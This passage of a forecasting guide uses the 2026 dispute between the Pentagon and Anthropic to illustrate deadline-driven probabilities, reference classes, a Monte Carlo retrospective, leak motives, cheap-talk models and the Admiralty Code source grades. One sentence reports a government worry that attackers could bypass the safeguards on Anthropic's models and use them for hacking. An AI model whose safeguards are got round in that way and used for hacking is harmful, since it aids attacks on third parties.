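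Ultimatums break the assumption of a constant rate more abruptly. When Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February, a forecaster who had put the chance of a designation at 10% a month and applied the formula mechanically would have given it about a 1% chance of happening by the deadline. But an ultimatum moves much of the probability into the hours around the deadline, because officials have said when they will act and will look weak if they don't. If the deadline passes without action, the monthly rate should probably be lower than it was before the ultimatum.

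Court calendars can also make an outcome more likely in some months than in others. Judge Lin held a hearing in California on 24 March and ruled two days later, so the forecast probability of a ruling by 31 March should have been much higher than that of a ruling by 20 March. A forecaster can account for this by giving each month its own probability. If the chances are 2%, 2% and then 50% in the month of a hearing, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.5, or 52%, nearly all of it from the third month.

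Some questions combine timing with outcome. Manifold's *Will the DC Circuit rule for Anthropic on the merits* (2026) would resolve "yes" only if the court ruled for Anthropic by 31 August. Its price at one point stood at 55%, on very little trading. To justify that price, a trader who saw a 70% chance of a ruling by the deadline would have had to believe that Anthropic had a 79% chance of winning it. That looks high for a court that had already refused to suspend the designation. The court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, after the deadline.

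In June, FutureSearch forecast a date for the return of Fable 5. Its median was 9 July, meaning it thought an earlier return was as likely as a later one. The model came back on 1 July. A median with a range around it lets a reader estimate the probability of a return by any deadline.

### Routes to each outcome

An outcome can usually come about in several ways, each easier to estimate than the outcome itself. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic's designation could have ended through a deal, a withdrawal by the Pentagon or a court order, though a higher court could have put such an order on hold. The designation could also have stayed in place.

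A stay is a court-ordered hold, and either side can ask for one. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to stay the designation, which would have freed the company from it. The government could have asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, to stay her injunction, which would have restored the designation. So a headline that a court "denied a stay" is bad news for Anthropic if the court is the D.C. Circuit and good news if it is the Ninth Circuit.

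Each route affects the three questions differently. A deal would probably bring a contract and end the designation. A withdrawal would end the designation without a contract. An injunction would reopen the civilian agencies to the lab, but the designation would not count as formally lifted. For each route, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of its steps, then adds the results for routes that lead to the same answer. The routes must not overlap, and their probabilities, together with that of "no change", must add up to 100%.

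### Earlier designations as base rates

The closest past cases come from two Pentagon lists of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, one under a 2020 executive order and one under section 1260H of a later defence act. A forecaster in a Metaculus tournament gathered these cases, in which six companies had sued, for a simulation published on 12 March, three days after Anthropic sued. The cases came from a list of 134 entities that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, had compiled and that the forecaster had checked only moderately.

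| Company | Pentagon list | Emergency relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | 2020 order | Injunction on day 39 | Pentagon withdrew the listing |
| Luokung (mapping) | 2020 order | Injunction on day 62 | Pentagon did not relist it |
| AMEC (chip equipment) | Section 1260H | Requested | Pentagon removed it before a ruling |
| YMTC (memory chips) | Section 1260H | Requested in December 2025 | Pending on 12 March 2026 |
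| DJI (drones) | Section 1260H | Not requested | Lost after 18 months |
| Hesai (lidar sensors) | Section 1260H | Not requested | Lost after 18 months |

These cases give a rough starting rate for most of the routes. Judges ruled on two requests for injunctions and granted both, and no higher court stayed either one. The Pentagon gave way once before a ruling and once about 60 days after an injunction. In the second case it described Xiaomi's removal as a mutual agreement, so Xiaomi counts as both a withdrawal and a deal. No change was by far the most common result, because about 127 listed companies never sued.

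Since March, the D.C. Circuit has found procedural errors in Hesai's designation but sent it back without cancelling it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The case would now belong in a count of company wins but not in a count of lifted designations.

### The simulation of 12 March

The Monte Carlo simulation drew a random result for each uncertain step, followed the results to an outcome, and repeated this 200,000 times to see how often each outcome occurred. The forecaster gave Lin an 83% chance of granting Anthropic relief in California and her order a 45% chance of also covering the section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit had a 70% chance of granting relief, with a median date of 30 March. There was an 85% chance that the government would seek an emergency stay of any loss, and about a 22% chance that a stay would take effect. The Pentagon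 withdrew the designation, with or without a deal, in about 8% of runs.

The main result is easy to approximate by hand. The chance that California would block both designations was 0.83 × 0.45, or 37%. The chance that California would block only one and the D.C. Circuit would block the other was 0.83 × 0.55 × 0.70, or 32%. The total is 69%, and removing 22% of that for stays leaves 54%. The simulation produced 49%, presumably because the D.C. Circuit sometimes ruled too late. Adding 8% for withdrawal to the simulation's figure gives 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that the designation would still stand on 1 May.

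That 43% combined several outcomes. In 13% of runs, Lin ruled narrowly and the D.C. Circuit had not acted against the other designation. In 12%, Anthropic won but the government obtained a stay, and in another 12%, Lin refused relief. Both courts refused relief in 5%, and the remaining 1% was a mix of odd cases.

An earlier version of the model returned 14%. The forecaster had assumed that either court could rule on both designations, so one win would free the company. With the inputs above and the two courts treated as independent, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.17 × 0.30, or 95%. But if each court can rule on only one designation, Anthropic needs to win in both, and the chance of that is 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%. Most of the error therefore came from misunderstanding which court could decide what, and running more simulations would not have corrected it. The forecaster had blended the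 model with the Metaculus community's estimate of 50%, which kept the combined forecast from falling below 23%. After fixing the mistake, the forecaster wrote that the community had been right to be less confident.

The corrected model still contained part of the mistake. The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites a provision that bars every other court from reviewing section 4713 actions. The forecaster knew that these challenges had to be brought in Washington and had noticed that Anthropic's California complaint did not mention the section 4713 designation, but still put the chance that Lin's order would cover it at 45%. Setting that input to zero in the hand calculation raises the chance that the designation survives from 38% to 47%, before allowing for a slow court.

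### What happened by 1 May

| Step | Estimate on 12 March | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California court grants relief | 83% | Granted on 26 March |
| That order covers section 4713 | 45% | It did not |
| D.C. Circuit grants relief | 70% | Refused on 8 April |
| Government seeks an emergency stay after a loss | 85% | It appealed but did not seek one |
| Pentagon withdraws the designation | About 8% | It did not |
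| Anthropic still designated on 1 May | 43% | Still designated under section 4713 |
| Anthropic still blocked in practice | 91% | By the Pentagon, yes; by other agencies, no |

The Metaculus question could resolve "no" only if neither designation was in force on 1 May. The D.C. Circuit did not hear the case until 19 May, so the section 4713 designation was still in force and the correct answer was "yes". This was close to the path to "yes" that the forecaster had considered most likely, a narrow win in California that left the other designation in place.

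The forecast's individual inputs are more informative than its final answer. The California case went as expected, and quickly. The government did not ask for a stay, perhaps because the surviving designation already let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. If so, the forecaster should have made the chance of a stay request depend on what happened in Washington.

The weakest input was the 70% for the D.C. Circuit, which mattered more than the 45%. With no help from California, lowering the D.C. Circuit figure to 30% raises the chance of survival in the hand calculation from 47% to 73%. The precedents did not support 70%, because trial judges had granted the Xiaomi and Luokung injunctions, while Anthropic was asking an appeals court for emergency relief under a different law.

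The 91% is harder to score because the forecaster described it variously as the chance that Anthropic would be "de facto blocked" on 1 May, the chance that it would stay blocked even if the designation were lifted, and the chance that its federal business would "in some deep sense" still be tailing off. The estimate was right about the Pentagon but looks wrong about the rest of the government. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called productive, and according to news reports around the same time, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos. In the California case, the government even argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, which Lin attributed to her injunction.

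The forecaster had expected agency heads appointed by Trump to avoid Anthropic regardless of court rulings, and contracting officers to be afraid of going first. That was a reasonable guess in early March, when agency after agency was cutting the company off. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which agencies had a strong reason to want. The simulation allowed for court rulings and a change of heart at the Pentagon, but not for the government needing the product.

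### Choosing among reference classes

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The Chinese military listings give very different rates depending on the group. Three companies got off the lists after suing. They make up about 2% of the roughly 130 listed companies, 60% of the five that sued and had a result by 12 March, and 100% of the three that sought emergency relief and had a result.

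The 2% comes mostly from companies that never went to court, so it is a poor guide to one that sued within days. The 100% comes from only three cases, which are too few for certainty. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns three out of three into 4/5, or 80%, close to the 83% used for California. The estimate also depends on which cases are included. The forecaster left out Esquel, a textile company that challenged a Commerce Department listing, reasoning that Commerce had used that power as intended. Esquel sought an injunction and lost. Including it makes three out of four, or 67% after the correction.

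The supply-chain powers have almost no history, with only one publicly reported use of either statute before Anthropic, in September 2025, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Its analysis concluded that the Anthropic designation "exceeds what the statute authorizes". Lin agreed about section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the same argument about section 4713. A strong legal argument can reasonably move an estimate some way from the base rate, but many readers moved theirs too far because they did not consider which judges would hear this one.

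Another possible comparison group is the D.C. Circuit's record on national security designations. Lin's ruling cites three such cases: Hesai and two older ones brought by Iranian opposition groups designated as terrorist organisations. In each, the court found procedural errors but left the designation in place. The sample is selected, because the ruling cites these cases while discussing when a court should leave a faulty designation standing. They still show that a company can win in that court and stay designated, an outcome the March simulation did not include.

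Choosing a reference class for each step usually works better than looking for one that matches the whole dispute. The Xiaomi group suits the question of whether a trial judge will grant an injunction. Lin's record helps there too, since she had granted an injunction on a similar theory in Thakur v. Trump and the Ninth Circuit had upheld her reasoning. The D.C. Circuit's cases suit the question of what that court will do. Where two groups are equally defensible, the forecaster can run the calculation with both. A D.C. Circuit input of 70% gives a 47% chance that the designation survives, and an input of 30% gives 73%. An estimate near 60% would therefore have been easier to defend on 12 March than either 47% or 73%.

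Morse predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably grant Anthropic's pending request to rehear its case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court sometimes steps in, but estimating how often also requires counting the similar rulings it left alone. The forecast may still be right. FutureSearch cites a second-hand report that the court has asked the government to respond to the petition, as it must before granting a rehearing.

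Even so, a likely rehearing is consistent with FutureSearch's 11% chance that the designation will be lifted by 21 May 2027. Granting a rehearing would cancel the panel's judgment but leave the Pentagon's designation in force until the full court ruled, and a comparable recent case took about six months just to reach argument. If there is a 60% chance of a rehearing, a 15% chance that the court then rules by the deadline and a 65% chance that it rules for Anthropic, the chance of Anthropic winning on rehearing by the deadline is about 6%. Adding 6% for a withdrawal or settlement makes 12%, and multiplying by FutureSearch's 90% chance that the California ruling survives gives about 11%. (FutureSearch seems to have confused the government's April appeal of the injunction with an appeal of the August judgment, but this probably doesn't change the 90% much.) With a deadline at the end of 2027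 and an 80% chance of a ruling by then, the chance of winning on rehearing would rise from 6% to 31%.

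## Who leaks during a negotiation, and why

After making a starting estimate, the forecaster works out who probably supplied each leak and why. The meaning of a report that Hegseth is "close" to a designation depends on whether Hegseth wanted it published or a worried subordinate slipped it to a reporter. Forecasters rarely learn the source's name, so they can at most list the plausible sources and give each a rough probability.

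### Motives for leaking

Stephen Hess, a Brookings Institution scholar of government and the press, sorted leaks into six types in a 1984 book. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, added several more, including the last two in this table. The examples are invented.

| Type | Aim | Example in a dispute with a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ego | Feel important | An aide retells an argument between superiors |
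| Goodwill | Earn credit with a reporter | Gossip from an official with no role in the talks |
| Policy | Win support for or against a proposal | A draft contract clause that one side dislikes |
| Animus | Settle a grudge | An embarrassing email from a rival |
| Trial balloon | Test reactions to a proposal | "Officials are considering" a compromise |
| Whistle-blower | Expose a perceived wrong | Evidence that an agency broke the law |
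| Internecine | Strengthen one agency or faction against another | One department's objections to another's plan |
| Counter-leak | Dispute an earlier leak | A second version of a meeting, hours after the first |

Hess thought ego was the most common motive for leaking, though perhaps not for major leaks. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) notes that former officials' accounts give more prominence to policy leaks. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak. Their most common reasons were to correct false information, draw attention to an issue or win outside support. Few people would admit in a survey that they leaked out of vanity, so these answers don't show that Hess was wrong.

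According to Hess's definitions in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, people who float a proposal in the press as a trial balloon usually want it rejected, because opposition is easier to generate than support. A report that the White House is considering a compromise with a lab is therefore decent evidence that someone has proposed one, but weaker evidence that the compromise will survive. The source may be someone who opposes it.

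The types also overlap, and some leaks fit none of them. Hess (2017) said in *On administration leaks* that leaks in the first weeks of the Trump presidency looked more like a war between the civil service and the president. The government leaks about Anthropic in 2026 mostly look more traditional, because reporters attributed them to senior officials whose message was close to the administration's public position.

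### Leaks that officials plant or tolerate

Pozen classifies disclosures by how far the president has approved them. A plant is a disclosure that the president or close aides arrange, and a true leak goes against their wishes. Most disclosures fall in between, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". In a pleak, a senior official talks to a reporter with general permission, or out of a habit that superiors tolerate, but nobody has cleared the particular remarks.

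Pozen places a disclosure on this scale by asking how close the source is to the president, how well the content matches what the president wants, and whether the president would accept that official disclosing it that way. The same questions work for a cabinet secretary. The Pentagon official who threatened Anthropic on 16 February was senior and described a step that Hegseth later took, so the remark was probably a plant or a pleak. A forecaster should treat such a remark as a move by the department. A true leak is more likely to reveal that someone inside the department disagrees.

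Reporters often can't tell whether a source has permission to talk, according to several whom Pozen interviewed, but some cases are clearer. According to Press Watchers, a site that criticises political journalism, the Axios reporter Jonathan Swan wrote in December 2019 that White House officials held approved calls with dozens of reporters once or twice a week and demanded that the reporters attribute the information to "senior administration officials".

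By 2013 the US government had brought only about a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the press since the Espionage Act of 1917. Pozen argues that this leniency is largely deliberate. If the government punished every unapproved leak, readers would assume that the remaining ones were plants, and planting would stop working. As evidence, he notes that agencies rarely use even easily imposed internal penalties. When he requested records of them, the State, Energy and Treasury departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found none. In a reply, Sagar (2013) gave more weight to legal, technological and political obstacles that make leaks hard to stop.

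If Pozen is right, an agency's inaction after an embarrassing story is some evidence that its leaders didn't mind the story, but on Sagar's view they may just have been unable to find or punish the source. Both were writing mainly about classified information. An agency has even less legal power over an official who describes an unclassified contract negotiation, so forecasters can infer little from the absence of a leak inquiry.

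### Inferring the source's side and aim

The attribution, the details, the timing and who benefits all help to identify a source. The 25 February Axios story about the Pentagon's questions to Boeing and Lockheed Martin shows how to combine these clues.

The attribution was "two sources with knowledge of those conversations". That fits people at the Pentagon and at the two contractors much better than it fits Anthropic's staff, who were not part of the conversations.

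Another source told Axios that the Pentagon planned to contact "all the traditional primes", meaning the largest weapons makers. A contractor the Pentagon had already called might not know who else it planned to call, so this detail suggests that the source was at the Pentagon.

The timing also fits. The Pentagon contacted the companies on a Wednesday and the story appeared the same day, two days before Hegseth's deadline, when Anthropic could still give in. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reporter may have chosen it. Pozen describes reporters who piece a story together from fragments and then tell the White House they are about to publish. Officials then cooperate so they can shape the story.

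The Pentagon also stood to benefit, since the story made its threat look more serious. Anthropic's supporters might have welcomed the story too, as proof that the Pentagon was bullying the company. A forecaster could reasonably assign a 70% chance that the main source was at the Pentagon, 20% that it was at a contractor and 10% that it was elsewhere.

How much these numbers matter depends on the claim. Once Lockheed had confirmed the contact, it no longer mattered who had leaked it. The source still mattered for Axios's inference that the military was leaning towards a designation, because the Pentagon could have arranged both the calls and the story to frighten Anthropic. A contractor had less reason to stage a threat, so a contractor's account would have been slightly better evidence of a real plan.

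The question of who benefits is the least reliable of the four clues. In November 2025 Bloomberg published the transcript of a call between the US envoy Steve Witkoff and an aide to Vladimir Putin. Politico's Playbook newsletter, quoted in Political Wire's *Who Leaked Steve Witkoff's Call with Putin Aide* (2025), presumed that the leaker disliked Witkoff's approach, but left open whether it was a rival in the administration or the "Deep State". Many people disliked the approach, so motive did little to identify the leaker. The leaker also needed access to the recording, which is a better clue.

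A leak can also hurt the side it comes from. Amodei's bitter internal memo reached the press on 4 March, while Michael was writing that the two sides were very close. Anthropic's negotiators had a lot to lose from its publication, but the leak must have come originally from someone who could read the company's internal messages.

### Threats and concessions in public

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make others believe a threat that would hurt it to carry out by making it impossible, or very damaging for itself, to back down. Publicity is one way to do this.

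Suppose a department would lose 2 units by giving up its demand and 5 units, in lawsuits and lost software, by punishing the lab. Its private threat to punish the lab is then a bluff, because it would lose less by giving in. If making the threat public adds 4 units of embarrassment to giving in, that loss rises to 6, and the department would lose less by punishing the lab. A leaked threat can therefore start as a bluff and become a commitment within days.

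The political scientist James Fearon calls the embarrassment of backing down from a public position an audience cost. His 1994 model of international crises, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, assumes that audience costs rise as a public confrontation continues. A lab's leaders face them too, and Amodei's public refusal on 26 February made it harder for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" the next day. When both sides commit themselves publicly, they can rule out a compromise that each would have accepted in private.

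A threat from an unnamed official creates a smaller audience cost than one from a named official. If the threat comes to nothing, no particular person has broken a promise, and the department can say that it was only reviewing its options. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes a second kind of costly signal, in which a government spends something up front, for example by mobilising troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind. The questions to contractors were a signal of this second kind, but they required little of the Pentagon, so a forecaster had reason to take them only somewhat more seriously than the threats.

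Researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, explain that they are hard to measure because leaders who faced large costs would foresee them and never back down, so nobody would observe the costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders avoid tying their hands so that they can stay out of the wrong war. Hegseth's ultimatum partly fits Reiter's view. He threatened either a designation or the Defense Production Act, which left him a choice, and the government could drop the second threat without seeming to retreat because it had carried out the first.

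Leaking a concession can damage a deal. A negotiator may be able to offer something in private that supporters would reject if they heard of it before seeing what they would get in return. In April 2026 President Trump kept saying that a deal with Iran was at hand. The New Republic's *Trump Press Sec Goes Full Cult as Damning War Leaks Humiliate Him*, an opinion piece hostile to Trump, reports that officials told CNN he had complicated the talks by implying that Iran had agreed to things it "hadn't yet agreed to". A government in Iran's position has to deny the claim or appear to have given way. So a leaked concession is evidence of an offer, but the leak may also make that offer less likely to last.

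### Talk that costs nothing

Most leaks about the state of talks carry no penalty for the source if they are wrong. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. In the model, the closer their interests are, the more information the message can convey.

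In a simple version of the model, the true chance of a deal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the source knows it. The reader wants an accurate estimate, while the source wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want, and both know this setup. Precise messages then fail, because a source who knows the chance is 0.5 would say 0.6, the reader would learn to subtract 0.1, and the source would exaggerate further.

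A source who wants the reader's estimate of the chance of a deal to be 0.1 too high can credibly send at most two messages, "far apart" when the chance is below 0.3 and "close" when it is above. The reader should then estimate 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of those ranges. When the chance is exactly 0.3, the source wants the reader to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so the source has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 the source prefers to say "far apart", so the reader can believe it. If the source wanted to raise the estimate by 0.25 or more, no message would carry any information.

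A report that a deal is "close" is informative if the source is only mildly biased, but it could mean anything from a poor chance to near certainty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that cheap talk conveys nothing in a pure contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When the two sides' interests are identical, it can convey everything. Government–lab talks fall between these cases, since both sides can gain from a contract but disagree about its terms. Readers also have to guess how biased the source is.

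*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A genuine leaked draft is close to the second case, so a forecaster should ask which pages are missing. If a lab's allies say that the government has accepted its terms but never produce the text, that is only slight evidence against the claim, because they may be protecting the talks or the person who has the draft.

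### Leaks in trade negotiations

The best systematic evidence on leaks during negotiations comes from trade talks. In *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, Castle and Pelc (2019) collected 120 leaks of negotiating documents from 2006 to 2015. They wanted to know whether leakers were trying to push the parties into more ambitious commitments ("offensive" leaks) or to get commitments withdrawn ("defensive" leaks).

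The leaks were disproportionately defensive. They clustered around new kinds of legal provision, and most appeared to come from the European Union. Castle and Pelc also found that leaks were more common when European parties' manifestos were, on average, more opposed to economic liberalisation. This correlation does not identify who leaked any particular document.

Researchers also studied one leak from the talks between Canada and the EU, using officials' internal messages and press coverage. A negotiating text got more negative coverage when it leaked than when governments officially released it. Since the wording was identical, the leak itself seems to have changed the coverage, though journalists may also have been more critical because the leak came first.

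The Canada–EU trade talks are also a warning against treating an announced deal as a signed one. The two sides declared in October 2013 that they had reached a deal, but they negotiated over the text for months afterwards, and by July 2014 the agreement was in jeopardy (Geist, 2016, *Industry Canada to Foreign Affairs After CETA Leaks*). That August, the German broadcaster ARD published 520 pages of the draft (Fox, *What the leaked EU-Canada trade paper means for TTIP*). The parties still signed the agreement in October 2016, three years after the announcement, so a forecaster who had treated the leak as fatal would have been wrong.

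Castle and Pelc's result only partly applies to disputes with AI labs. In February 2026 Anthropic was the party trying to limit its commitments, so by analogy it should have been the main leaker. But the leaked threats came from government officials who wanted Anthropic to concede more. One likely reason is that the Pentagon could punish Anthropic, while trade negotiators mostly have to persuade each other. Castle and Pelc also counted leaked documents, whereas the February leaks were mostly conversations, so their finding is more useful for judging who leaked a draft contract than who leaked a threat.

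*Negotiating with your mouth full*, a draft paper by Kleine, uses data on meal breaks at EU ministers' meetings between 1990 and 2018 to study whether opening official sessions to the public pushes the real discussion into breaks where nobody takes minutes. If labs and agencies respond to leaks and lawsuits by moving discussions off the record, later disputes will leave fewer emails and other documents than this one did.

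### Factions within one government

In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick vouched for Anthropic, and Michael contradicted him a day later. Both spoke on the record, so we know who gave each account and can see how factional accounts arise.

Commerce and the Pentagon had been in separate disputes with Anthropic. Yang (2026) explains in Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, that Commerce feared attackers could bypass the safeguards on Mythos and Fable and use the models for hacking. Lutnick and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, worked together to settle that dispute, which ended in June. They appeared together at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on the day of Lutnick's remarks. The Pentagon's dispute, over military use, was still in court.

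Curi reports that when Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "They've done what we asked." That was true if "we" meant Commerce. Michael could be equally sincere, because Anthropic had not given the Pentagon what it wanted. Each also had an interest in his account, since Lutnick could present the June settlement as a success and Michael was defending a designation he had recommended.

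If reporters had quoted both men as "a senior administration official", readers would have seen two officials contradicting each other about the same fact. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by asking which agency controls the outcome being forecast. Lutnick's remark was a good reason to lower the probability of new export controls on Anthropic, but it was weak evidence that the Pentagon would withdraw its designation, which it had not done by late November.

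Officials in the same government may also know different things. After the Canada–EU leak, Canada's industry ministry had to ask its foreign ministry for a copy of the text, according to the title of Geist's article. A senior official whose department doesn't have the text may be guessing about the terms.

A faction losing an internal argument may have the most reason to call a reporter, because the winners can just carry out their policy. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director whom Pozen quotes, wrote that the State Department leaks when others are forcing it into a policy its people dislike. A story full of officials' objections to a plan can therefore mean that the plan is about to go ahead.

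### When a self-interested source is right

A forecaster can judge a leaked claim by asking whether the source would have made it even if it were false. Many readers discount any claim that serves its source, which has some merit because people repeat convenient claims whether or not they are true. But a convenient claim is not evidence for the opposite, so a forecaster who thinks the Pentagon is less likely to carry out a threat because it was leaked has gone too far.

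In early December 2019 President Trump told reporters that he had no deadline for a trade deal with China and in some ways liked the idea of waiting until after the 2020 election. The next day Bloomberg quoted "people familiar with the talks", who said that Trump was speaking off the cuff and that the talks were not stalling. If these sources were US officials, they had good reason to calm markets and keep the Chinese side at the table, so a forecaster who dismissed every leak from a source with a motive would have ignored them. Nine days after the report, the two governments announced a first-phase agreement.

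The rule would have done even worse on the Pentagon's February threats, which served the officials who leaked them and which Hegseth then largely carried out. A threat helps its source in bargaining whether it is a bluff or a plan, so a reader can't use that benefit to tell which it is. It is more useful to ask whether the source's side can carry out the threat without anyone else's agreement, and whether it has started to prepare.

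Some self-serving claims are true only within narrow limits. In the 25 February story, an unnamed Boeing executive said that Boeing had once sought a partnership with Anthropic, which was "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". That suited the Pentagon, a major Boeing customer. The executive may well have described those failed talks accurately, but Claude was already running on the military's classified systems, so the remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's general attitude to defence work.

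### Misread motives

Motives are easy to misjudge, and the best protection is to write down early what each interpretation predicts. If the February threats were a bluff, the Pentagon would probably have extended its deadline or softened its terms as Friday approached, whereas if it planned to carry them out, it would probably have started preparing to operate without Claude. The calls to contractors fit the second interpretation better, though not conclusively.

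The official who promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" also told Axios that the split would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". The official may have been speaking from a grudge, but was also admitting that the designation would hurt the Pentagon, which a bluffer had reason to play down. This is modest evidence that the threat was serious, since admitting the harm can also make a threat sound more determined. The two courts later disagreed about the motive, but forecasters didn't need to settle it, because either motive led to the same designation.

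Sometimes there is no leaker. Pozen notes that angry officials often suspect a betrayal when a reporter has only pieced together public material. Disputes with labs produce many court filings, contract notices and posts on X, so a forecaster should check whether each detail in a story appears in one of these before speculating about who leaked it.

An official response can also show that a forecaster was wrong about who was behind a leak. If the forecaster thinks Pentagon leaders planted a story and the Pentagon then specifically rejects it, the source was probably speaking for a faction, or the leaders have changed their minds. A vague reply is much weaker evidence. For example, the Pentagon spokesman's mild statement after the 16 February threat did not contradict the unnamed official.

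## Grading sources, and how often anonymous reports prove right

A forecaster with a rough idea of who supplied a leak still has to decide how far to believe it. Military intelligence staffs have graded reports from hidden sources since the 1940s, and psychologists have tested whether everyone who uses the grades understands them the same way. Finance researchers have counted how often merger rumours come true. None of this work concerns AI labs, so it needs some adapting.

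### The Admiralty Code

The Admiralty Code grades a source's reliability from A to F and a claim's credibility from 1 to 6. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. Whoever receives a report assigns both grades, and an analyst who may know nothing else about the source uses them to decide how much weight to give the report. The descriptions here paraphrase a 2003 NATO standard.

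| Grade | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has a good record, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Staff have used the source occasionally and have some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | The source's record deserves no confidence |
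| F | Cannot be judged | The source has no record |
| 1 | Confirmed | A different source has already reported the same thing |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make the claim likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Nothing confirms the claim, but it fits known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or known behaviour |
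| 6 | Cannot be judged | Nothing exists to compare the claim with |

The letter grade depends on the source's record, and the number grade on how well the claim fits with everything else the grader knows. NATO tells graders to judge the two separately. A source with an excellent record can pass on a mistake (A5), and a habitual liar can report something that others confirm (E1).

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for judging, though people easily misread them as the worst grades. A first-time source gets an F, however honest. Nearly every unnamed source is an F to a newspaper reader, who can't connect the source with anything the same person said before.

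### Tests of the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, studied how US soldiers graded short field reports during an Army exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both a letter and a number grade. Of those that did, 87% had grades of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

Some matching between the letter and the number is reasonable, since good sources tend to bring good information. But a grade that three-quarters of reports receive does little to help an analyst choose between them. The soldiers may have chosen one grade and copied it to the other scale. If so, an analyst who treats the letter and the number as separate evidence counts the source's reputation twice.

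In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with those the school considered correct. The officers differed from the school on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow chart of simple questions meant to lead them to the right grade did not help.

These results concern how people assign grades, but Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how people interpret them. Samet asked 37 Army captains, all near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, to imagine a report predicting that their camp would be attacked the next day. For each combination of grades, the captains stated the probability of an attack. The table gives their average answers.

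| | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| Claim 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Claim 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Claim 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| Claim 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

On average, one step down the credibility scale (the number) lowered the captains' probability estimates by 15 percentage points, and one step down the reliability scale (the letter) lowered them by 7. They gave a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1, 75%) about the same probability as a possibly true claim from a completely reliable one (A3, 74%). That makes sense if the claim really was confirmed, because the original source's reliability then hardly matters.

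The captains' estimates varied widely around the averages. When they saw only a source grade of C, "fairly reliable", their estimates ran from 40% to 80%, and for D, "not usually reliable", from about 15% to 70%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every grade and still make very different forecasts. Samet had dropped 12 officers for incoherent answers, so an unscreened group might disagree even more.

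The captains did largely agree on the order of the grades. Their rankings of the 25 combinations had an average pairwise correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Each captain's answers were also fairly stable when Samet repeated the tasks two weeks later. But in about a third of cases, a captain's choice between two reports didn't clearly match the probabilities that the same captain had given them.

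Most of the captains did not believe the two ratings could be separated as NATO prescribes. Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the letter carried no information about the number, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently. In a closing questionnaire, 21 favoured replacing the two scales with one. Samet suggested a single number for how likely the report was to be true, based on all the available information, including the source's track record.

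One weakness of the experiment is that the captains knew nothing about how likely an attack was before the report arrived, and a sensible estimate depends on that. A B3 report of an attack on a quiet base should leave an analyst less convinced than the same report about a base under siege.

Later studies qualify some of Samet's findings. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, did not find that analysts gave the two scales unequal weight. They found that analysts who rated the same item twice were less consistent when its grades clashed, as in A5, than when they matched.

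Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts judged E1 more accurate than A5, which agrees with Samet, but they rated the grades in two less extreme clashing pairs about equally accurate. The public showed no clear preference in any of the three pairs.

Kelly and colleagues, however, found no such effect of clashing grades when they measured inconsistency in a way that did not favour extreme answers. Their analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. They suspect that the earlier result came from the scoring method. So there is no good reason to think that reports with clashing grades, such as A5 or E1, are especially hard to judge, although people don't judge any graded report very consistently.

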